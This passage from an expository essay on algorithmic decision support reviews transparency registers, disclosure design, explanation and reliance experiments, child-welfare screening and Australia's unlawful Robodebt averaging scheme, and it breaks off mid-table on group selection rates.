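People can learn where a system fails only if somebody already knows its failures and they follow a pattern that is easy to remember. Teaching this would have been difficult for the AMS algorithm, because its errors followed no simple rule.

### Public registers and notices

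The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) covers the office that uses a model, which model cards leave out. Public bodies describe their tools in a template, and anyone can read the completed descriptions on a website. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), the standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or that interact directly with the public.

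The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), guidance for an earlier version of the standard, includes an example of a fictional council that uses software to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The council's record names the head of the education division as the person accountable. It describes what a case officer sees on screen, who reviews the recommendations, and how parents can appeal. The council also tracks how many recommendations its staff override and how many appeals succeed. A case officer could learn a good deal about her role from this. The example is weaker on training, where the council writes only that officers learn "how to use the tool and troubleshoot" and doesn't mention where the tool goes wrong, which Cai's pathologists would have asked about.

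However, the guidance doesn't list such officers among the main readers. The summary is meant for the general public, and the detail for journalists, civil society groups and other public bodies.

#### What members of the public wanted to know

This two-tier division matches the findings of BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government unit then working on the standard. The researchers recruited 36 people, and 32 finished. Over about four weeks, participants discussed algorithms in recruitment, policing and parking, and designed their own notices.

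They wanted everything to be public, although they expected to look at it only if something went wrong for them. They proposed telling affected people up front what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it and how to ask questions, and putting the rest on a website. For the full record, they ranked human oversight sixth in importance, risks seventh and technical details last.

A caseworker would probably rank these differently. A job applicant first needs to know that an algorithm is involved, but the recruiter using it already knows that and needs to know the risks. The study involved a small group that the researchers chose for its variety, and it is good evidence about notices to affected persons but not about what to show users on screen.

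#### How much organisations publish

The UK government made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for its departments on 6 February 2024. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 59 records had been published by May 2025, 53 of them within the past year. One covers RentSense, which Camden Council in London uses to identify tenants who are falling behind on rent. By 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article adds that government departments had met their target of publishing a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. This is progress, although the departments themselves identify which tools are relevant.

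Australia offers a check from outside. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) found 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, and in October 2025 it looked for any mention of this on their websites. It asked whether an ordinary person could find out, with simple searches, if an agency used automation. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* gives the results:

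- 4 agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making.
- 9 mentioned it without confirming that they used it.
- 10 did not mention it.

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy or guidelines on automation, and none of the four that disclosed using it clearly explained how it worked in practice. One agency stated that it used no AI in decisions without human oversight. However, its online portal calculated fees automatically, and the OAIC found no disclosure of this in the places it searched.

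The 19 agencies may not have been hiding anything, since an agency can have the authority to automate and never use it, and the OAIC did not ask whether they used it. In the text of its review, the OAIC reports two further agencies that probably used automation without disclosing it, although the appendix marks three. The review also covers systems as simple as a benefit calculator, so it is about more than decision support. Still, a person affected by a decision would have learned little from most of these websites. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes a similar problem with the AI statements that Australian agencies have had to publish since February 2025. A change to Australian privacy law adds another duty to disclose.

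### How much to tell

Too much information can leave users worse off than a moderate amount. René Kizilcec tested this in *How Much Information?* (2016) with students on an online course who graded one another's work. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless graders. One group of students saw only their final grade, a second also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third got the explanation plus the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

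Students who received the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who received a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the original grades and their adjustment to the explanation removed this benefit.

#### The E-meter

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, used a program called the E-meter, which rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It has a list of 600 weighted words and adds up the weights of those that appear in the writing. Its ratings are wrong by about 16 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, people saw only a meter that moved as they wrote. In the other, the program also coloured each word according to its weight.

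The researchers showed both versions to 74 people in an animation with Latin filler text. The participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, although both versions used the same calculation. After they used each version to write about an emotional experience, exactly half preferred the coloured words and half preferred the plain meter. Some found the colours distracting. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter said it considered the context of what they wrote, although neither version did.

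In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), the same researchers gave 41 people one version of the E-meter each. They compared how positive or negative people felt their own text was with how positive or negative they thought the meter had rated it. Among the 23 who saw only the meter, those with a larger gap between the two thought it much less accurate (a correlation of −0.90). Among the 18 who also saw coloured words, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance (−0.18). The colours reassured people who disagreed with the rating, because they could see how the program had arrived at it, but unsettled people who agreed with it, because they noticed mistakes in single words.

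Springer and Whittaker treat this loss of confidence as a problem for designers. Whether it is also a problem for users depends on what the colours made them doubt. One participant, who had written "I was not thrilled", saw that the program counted "thrilled" as very positive, and was right to trust the program less. Several of the 12 students interviewed objected that the program treated the word "I" as slightly negative, but other research supports that pattern, so they lost confidence for a bad reason. The experiments measured how accurate the E-meter seemed, so they can't show whether the colours made people better at spotting its errors.

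#### Disclosure in stages

Springer and Whittaker propose giving information in steps, as the user asks for it. The E-meter would at first show only its rating. Pressing a button would show a sentence about how it works, pressing again would show the few words that counted most, and further presses would show the other words and details of the data and the model. One student they interviewed wanted something like this. After seeing the coloured words, the student pointed at the button again and asked whether it would show more, hoping to learn why the system worked that way, and was disappointed to hear that it would not.

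For a medical system, they suggest starting with a patient's risk score and a short explanation. A doctor who wanted more could see the factors that contributed most, then similar patients and their outcomes, and finally a tool for changing the patient's details to see how the score changes. This seems a sensible way to avoid overwhelming people with detail, but neither paper tested it against showing everything at once.

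Showing explanations only on request also has a weakness in decision support. Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simple feedback at first that hides possible errors. Hidden errors may do little harm to someone writing a diary entry, but a doctor who is satisfied with a score has no reason to press the button for an explanation, and she may be the one who most needs to know that the score is unreliable for this patient. The system should therefore automatically show known failures that apply to the case, and can leave the details of how it works until users ask for them.

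### Accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors do not need to know how an algorithm works to use it. He points out that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use both because patients got better.

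Explanations in medicine have also often been wrong. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, a convincing theory can lead doctors to keep using a harmful treatment, and only a careful test will reveal the harm. London concludes that being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and verify its accuracy. If insisting on explanations leads to less accurate systems, patients will receive worse diagnoses.

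This is a strong argument against demanding reasons for every output. The apartment experiments also support it, since people who could see a model's weights were no better at using the model. But information about the whole system matters more when outputs come without reasons, because a doctor without an explanation can rely only on the system's validation.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest scans for signs of a lung disease. The provider tested it on 2,000 patients, and it was correct for 1,900 of them, or 95 per cent. A doctor now uses it for a man who has had part of a lung removed. Only 20 of the test patients had had such an operation, and the program was correct for 12 of them.

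The overall accuracy doesn't show this, because without those 20 patients it would have been 95.4 per cent instead of 95. The doctor can't conclude much from the figure of 12 out of 20 either, since the true rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. If the provider had tested nobody with this history, she would have no figure for these patients.

London can answer this, because he wants hospitals to use such systems only for tasks on which they have been validated. Doctors take a similar approach when a drug has been tested only on adults and the patient is a child. They may still prescribe it, but on their own judgement and with more caution. On this view, the man with the operation falls outside the cases on which the program has been validated, so the doctor should read the scan herself.

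The doctor can follow that rule only if she knows the range, so she needs a datasheet for the validation data and results by group. She must also decide which differences matter. Every patient differs from the 2,000 in some way, and some differences, such as being left-handed, are irrelevant. An old operation matters because it changes how a lung looks on a scan. To recognize that, she needs some idea of what the program responds to, which is a small part of the explanation London thinks she can do without. An explanation of the particular output might also help if it showed that the program had reacted to the scar.

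A doctor may not think to look for differences between her patient and the patients in the validation data. In the apartment experiments, people corrected a bad prediction more when they were warned that the apartment was unusual. The hospital could give doctors a similar warning by having the program compare each new patient with the validation data and display, next to the result, "20 patients with previous lung surgery in the test, 12 correct". The comparison would catch only recorded differences, so a doctor who notices something else about the patient would still have to ask whether the test had covered it.

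## Judging whether the system is good enough to rely on

A hospital deciding whether to adopt the chest-scan program needs to know how often the program is right across all its patients, and whether doctors diagnose better with it than without it. A doctor using the program has to decide whether to follow it for the patient in front of her. Even a program worth adopting can be wrong about a particular patient, such as the man who has lost part of a lung, and a poor program will still be right about many patients.

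Test results largely answer the hospital's question, but the doctor can't tell from them which patients the program is wrong about. Advocates of explanations hope to help her spot these cases, because if she can see why the program reached its result, she should notice when the reasons are bad.

### One hundred loan applications

Suppose a loan officer has to approve or refuse 100 applications, and somebody later establishes the right answer in every case. On her own, the officer would be right in 70 cases. The bank's system is right in 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cases divide like this:

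| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officer right** | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| **Officer wrong** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With only two possible answers, the officer and the system agree in 62 cases, including six in which both are wrong. The system's advice gives her no reason to change her mind in any of them. Everything depends on the 38 cases in which they disagree:

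| What the officer does when they disagree | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 75 |
| Always follows the system | 80 |
| Follows it in 20 of the 24 cases where it is right and 7 of the 14 where it is wrong | 83 |
| Always picks the right side | 94 |

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and underreliance means overruling it when it is right.

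If the officer can't tell the 24 cases from the 14, she will follow the system in the same share *p* of each group. She will then make 70 + 10*p* right decisions, which is at most 80. She and the system together beat the system alone only if she corrects more errors among the 14 cases than she introduces among the 24, which requires her to recognise at least some of the system's errors. Researchers call it complementary performance when the pair does better than either the person or the system would alone.

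The opportunity to improve on the system also depends on how the officer's mistakes overlap with the system's. If she were wrong in every case where the system was wrong, she could never improve on it, however well she understood it.

### Two ratios for reliance

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that look only at these disagreements. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

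relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user starts wrong, the system is right and the user ends right ÷ all cases where the user starts wrong and the system is right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user starts right, the system is wrong and the user ends right ÷ all cases where the user starts right and the system is wrong

The officer who makes 83 right decisions has a RAIR of 20/24, or 83 per cent, and an RSR of 7/14, or 50 per cent. For her 100 applications, the two ratios determine the result:

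right decisions = 56 + 24 × RAIR + 14 × RSR

An older measure of overreliance is the share of the system's wrong answers that the user ends up agreeing with. By this measure, even an officer who never looked at the screen would have an overreliance of 30 per cent, because she would agree with six of the system's 20 wrong answers. Schemmer's ratios leave those six cases out.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the older approach and ten used the newer ratios, which is one reason the results are hard to compare. Twenty of the 22 tested novices rather than people who make such decisions for a living.

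The ratios also require recording what the user thought before seeing the advice, which may change what she does next. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that the longer people spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it.

### Sound reliance and bad luck

Both the older measure and the ratios grade users by how the case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it. Two loan applications might have identical entries and receive identical advice from the system, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the advice was appropriate for the first borrower and inappropriate for the second, although no one could have told the two apart.

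They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which reliance is appropriate if the user follows the system whenever she should expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the system is right 99.999 per cent of the time, she should follow it when in doubt, and she has done nothing wrong even if the system turns out to be wrong this time.

People's reliance on an AI can also be perfect when graded by outcome, even though their decisions are poor. In Fok and Weld's example, Avery sorts images correctly 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. They get help from an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but they can check its answers perfectly. Both accept its correct answers and sort the remaining images themselves, so they rely on it equally well, but Avery gets 82 per cent right and Blake 55 per cent.

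This matters for a caseworker at an employment office whose system estimates probabilities. If she follows a correct estimate that a client has a 61 per cent chance of finding work, and the client doesn't find it, she has been unlucky rather than careless. Her manager can judge her strategy only over many clients, and only if the office has checked the system's calibration. In an experiment with known right answers, judging decisions by their outcomes is a reasonable shortcut, and nearly all the results below depend on it.

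### Explanations and accuracy

By 2020 several research teams had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI was far better than the people. In one, participants working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together about 75 per cent. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their score. If a colourful chart led the loan officer to follow the system in 80 per cent of disagreements instead of 30, she would go from 73 to 78 right decisions, even if she chose at random when to follow it.

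Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level, and some saw both of these and an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words or phrases. Participants who judged reviews learned after each answer whether it was right, and could earn a bonus by doing better than the AI.

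On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People shown the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those also shown highlighted words 88 per cent. People working with the AI did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations added no measurable improvement on any of them. Replacing the computer's highlights with phrases one of the researchers picked by hand didn't help either, so poor explanations can't be the whole reason for the lack of improvement.

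The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer accepted that answer more often whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers tried to counter this by also highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve.

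The experiment is good evidence that explanations of this kind don't help people spot errors. It is weaker evidence that showing confidence helps, because no group saw a recommendation without it. The improvement from 82 to 89 per cent may have come from the recommendation alone.

#### Clinicians and biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they also saw explanations of those predictions.

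The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients above a certain age. Without explanations, these models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations were images highlighting parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them, and the small difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

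People most want explanations in situations like this, where a trained user has a model with a serious fault and a picture that shows the fault. The clinicians were reading written cases online, and they might have been more careful, or more hurried, with a patient they had examined.

#### The picture up to 2026

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found a similar pattern. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to improve performance where people on their own had been better than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI had been better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing bad advice about it. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. *Does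 More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis with the same result for explanations.

Individual studies do find effects, but often both good and bad ones. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they only listed the important features. But people who saw examples also gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overruled wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, so there is no sign that explanations helped them catch mistakes.

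*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of a recommendation from that of its explanation. In each puzzle, the 27 master's students had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer after seeing each.

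| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues advise caution about this experiment because it had so few participants that it could have missed a modest benefit. They then divided 100 other students into five groups and gave them a harder set of puzzles. Students without help solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI advice solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. Those four groups saw either the bare answer, a written explanation, a heat map or the probability of each option, and the differences among them were no larger than chance would produce.

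### Making users think first

People may ignore the content of an explanation and treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed a remedy from medicine called a cognitive forcing function, which is anything, such as a checklist, that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think.

The researchers analysed the answers of 199 online workers to questions about photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and was right about the ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the simple versions, the suggestion appeared at once, sometimes with a note about the AI's confidence. In the forcing versions, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30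 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. Another version had no AI.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a simple explanation were right six times less often than people with no AI. Many of them could have found the ingredient themselves but accepted the AI's suggestion. Forcing people to think improved their accuracy, but they still did much worse than people without the AI.

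Across all meals, however, the forcing versions were no better than the simple ones. *Does More Advice Help?* describes the reason, which is that forcing functions reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital might accept a few more unnecessary second readings to miss fewer tumours, while an online shop would have no reason to accept a similar trade-off.

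People also found the forcing versions more complex. Across the experiment, the more people trusted a version and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An organisation that picks the design its staff like best may therefore get the one with which they catch the fewest errors. The benefit of forcing also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work found both the best ingredient and the best replacement 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without. For other people the figures were 6 and 3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

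### What checking costs

Another view is that people who accept wrong advice have decided, more or less deliberately, that checking isn't worth the trouble. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between accepting the system's answer, which takes no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake, and working on the case, which takes effort. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the work noticeably easier. The explanations in many earlier experiments didn't do this. For example, reading an AI's explanation of a short text takes about as long as reading the text.

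Across five studies, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance, since people could solve the maze almost as quickly as they could check the route. It also made no difference in 25 by 25 mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would. In 50 by 50 mazes, where following the coloured line was much easier than finding the way out, people with the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers. The other studies varied the effort and the reward, and people overrelied less when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer earned them more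 money.

The experiments show that overreliance depends on circumstances, which suggests that better workplace design could reduce it. But explanations were especially helpful in the mazes because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. When a model is wrong about a job-seeker, its explanation usually looks like all the others.

Spillner and colleagues studied a case in which people had little to gain from checking an AI's suggestions. They asked people to predict which Portuguese university students would drop out, using a table of grades, debts and family background. The 283 participants in the analysis first gave their own answer. In a second step, they saw the AI's suggestion, in most groups with an explanation of which facts had influenced it, and answered again. People spent less than five seconds on this second step in 44.8 per cent of cases. The researchers had also hidden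 an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were reading it, and 87 per cent of those shown that explanation missed the instruction.

That test came up in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so skipping the explanation was sensible. People took nearly twice as long when the AI disagreed with them. Even then, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. In Schemmer's terms, that is a RAIR of 48 per cent and an RSR of 66 per cent. A loan officer with those ratios would make about 77 right decisions out of 100, more than she would on her own but fewer than if she always followed the system.

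A long explanation held people's attention but did not make them better at telling whether the AI was right. Participants with no experience of AI who read the explanation as text switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong.

### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

Fok and Weld account for all these results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the user verify that the recommendation is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the system arrived at its answer. The examples below are theirs, except for the third column, which describes the check in each case.

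| Task | Explanation | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a way out of this maze? | The route | Whether the route crosses a wall |
| Where was Einstein born? | A sentence from a trusted source | Whether the sentence names the town |
| Is this film review positive? | The words that counted most | Only whether those words sound positive |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | How much each input counted | Nothing about what the defendant will do |

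Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. In such tasks, people can benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than they are, because they can check its answers and keep only the right ones.

In the film review, the highlighted words can all be positive even though the writer ends by calling the film terrible, so the user sees good reasons for a wrong answer. A user can also reject a right answer because the reasons look absurd. Sometimes an explanation does expose a gross error. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor knows something is wrong. But she has learned only that she can't use the program's answer, so she still has to read the scan herself.

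On this view, a faithful explanation, one that matches what actually produced the output, is no better for a single decision than an unfaithful one that also lets the user check the answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help users learn over time what a system can do, and that they are useful for audits and for finding faults in a model. This fits the apartment-price experiments, in which the visible weights helped the researchers more than the participants.

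#### The account against the evidence

To support their view, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Twenty-one of those showed no complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three, the pair outperformed both, but it was unclear whether the explanation contributed. In all five results where people could verify the answer, the pair did better than either alone. These five came from one maze task and four tasks in which people answered questions with the help of a text or an argument.

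The close fit calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes, an experiment on trivia questions, is also open to dispute. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the experiments where the AI alone outperformed a person and the AI working together. They also noted that the published study gave no exact figure for the AI's accuracy.

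Fok and Weld class the explanations that Bansal and colleagues wrote for LSAT logic questions as ones that don't allow verification. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues used the same kind of question with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Students who read a language model's explanations did better than the AI, answering 72.5 per cent of questions correctly, while those who read the explanations from the earlier experiment answered 55.5 per cent correctly. Each group had only 20 students. If the result holds up, whether people can verify an answer depends on how the explanation is written as well as on the task, and researchers will need a way to establish in advance whether an explanation allows it. They could, for instance, time how long people take to detect a wrong answer with and without the explanation. Researchers came close to this in the maze studies, where they deliberately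 varied how much effort it took to check an answer.

On the book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations of the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were ones that people working alone rarely made, so the highlights in the explanations may simply have drawn attention to something obvious.

Fok and Weld's account is probably right in outline, which is a problem for decision support. Most of the systems that caseworkers, judges and loan officers use predict what a person will do, and even a good explanation doesn't let users verify such a prediction in advance. For example, nobody can verify in January that Maria will find 90 days of work by July.

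The caseworker can check some of the information behind the prediction, such as whether the record shows the right number of spells of unemployment, whether the child-care entry is still true, and whether a job offer that arrived yesterday has been included. An explanation that lists the inputs makes this quick. It can show her that a score is based on wrong information, but not whether a correctly calculated score will come true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence for their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This suggests that looking at the evidence and looking at the explanation are different habits, but the correlations were weak, and sceptical people may simply be more likely to look at evidence.

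### Child-welfare screening

Laboratory tasks usually give the person and the system the same information. At work, users often know things that the system doesn't, and they may recognise a bad score without any explanation. The best-known evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody there reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the worker a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The county investigates reports with the highest scores by default, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override the default.

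For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores shown with the correct ones. The workers had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it meant going to a supervisor.

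This is appropriate reliance by experienced people in real work, with serious consequences for families. It fits the point about inputs, since the fault lay in the data and the workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. However, a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct data, and a correctly calculated score can still misjudge a child's situation. The pattern also doesn't show that workers knew a score was faulty. They may have kept to their own view of the case, which would make them overrule misleading scores more often without suspecting a fault.

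For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues interviewed workers at a child-welfare agency and watched them handle cases to learn how they thought about the agency's scoring tool. The workers had little official information about how the tool calculated its scores, so they formed theories from the scores they saw. People form similar folk theories about social media feeds, but the workers' theories could affect a family's future. Workers also relied on what they knew about a case beyond the data, such as the circumstances behind a report. Pressure from the organisation influenced them too, so a worker who followed a score had not necessarily judged it to be right.

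The two studies suggest that people can sensibly overrule a system with only a rough idea of how it works, provided they know their cases well and have the authority to disagree. Better information might still have helped, because a worker who has to guess which records the score reflects may count a fact twice or not at all.

Some disagreements between the workers and the tool arose because the workers were judging something different from what the tool predicts. The tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, whereas the workers were asking whether the child was safe now. A family can have a high score because of a long history, even if there is no emergency this week. A worker who then decides against an investigation may be right about the child's safety while the tool's two-year estimate is also accurate, but a researcher who measured her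 decision against the outcome the tool predicts would record it as underreliance.

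## Judging whether the use is legal

A user can sometimes check in an afternoon whether a system follows the law, whereas nobody can check in January whether Maria will find work by July. To check legality, the user needs to know both the rule the software applies and the statute it is supposed to carry out. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this because its unlawful central rule was short and simple.

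### Robodebt

Australians who receive social security payments have to report what they earn each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight falls as their income rises. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated system known as Robodebt to find people it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a class action settlement, describes the method. The system took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If this suggested an overpayment, the person got a letter asking for an explanation. People who didn't send enough payslips or bank statements then received a debt notice based on the average.

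An example with invented figures shows what was wrong with this. Suppose a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight. Recipients can earn 200 dollars a fortnight before the payment falls, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. Daniel earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. His tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

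| Each fortnight out of work | Daniel's real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income above the first $200 | $0 | $800 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $400 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |

Daniel received 600 dollars a fortnight, which was what he was due. The averaged figure makes it look as if he was overpaid 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of 5,200 dollars. The tax record is correct, but it doesn't show when he earned the money. Somebody who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year would have the same record, and the averaged calculation would be right for them.

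A caseworker could see the legal problem without statistics. For youth allowance, one of the payments with a fortnightly income test, the statute counted income in the fortnight in which it was "first earned, derived or received" (quoted in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*, High Court of Australia, 2026). Averaging moves income into fortnights in which the person may have earned nothing.

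The government conceded this in November 2019, in the case of Deanna Amato. The benefits agency, Centrelink, had claimed she owed $2,754 for support she received as a student in 2012, and had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87, according to Carney (2019). The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that Centrelink had divided her income for the year equally across 26 fortnights. The court found "no probative material" for the assumption that she had earned it evenly.

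By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court declared a debt invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant income. Some people in the class action had debts that officials had worked out from payslips and bank statements, and the judge thought their claims would probably fail. To judge whether a particular debt was lawful, a caseworker therefore had to know what evidence it was based on as well as the formula.

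People who could see the rule had enough information to judge that it was unlawful, but they could not stop it. Carney writes that legal experts had explained three years earlier why the scheme was wrong in law and in arithmetic. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government neither followed these decisions nor appealed against them, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

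### What legality usually depends on

The law differs between countries and between fields, but disputes about decision-support systems tend to turn on the same facts:

- whether the organisation has a legal basis for making this decision in this way, and for using the data
- whether the law permits each input
- whether results differ between groups such as men and women, and if so, whether the organisation can justify the difference
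- whether a person really makes the decision
- whether the affected person can find out about the decision and contest it.

A list of an algorithm's inputs can be enough to show that its use may be illegal. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked for an explanation after a system automatically rejected his loan application. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He didn't need to know how the system weighted these inputs to see that he had grounds for a complaint.

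Users have to check the inputs against more than one law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health, ethnic origin and some other matters, but not sex or age. A loan officer who checked the inputs only against the GDPR would therefore have found nothing wrong with counting sex against the Finnish applicant. She would have had to check equality law to find the problem.

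People can also be formally allowed to contest a decision but have little practical chance of doing so. Robodebt's letters invited people to correct the figures, but the periods under review were sometimes years in the past, and many people found it very hard to get old payslips from former employers. Amato's letters had gone to an old address.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

Unequal outcomes are invisible in a single file. Suppose an employer's software recommends candidates for interview:

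| | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
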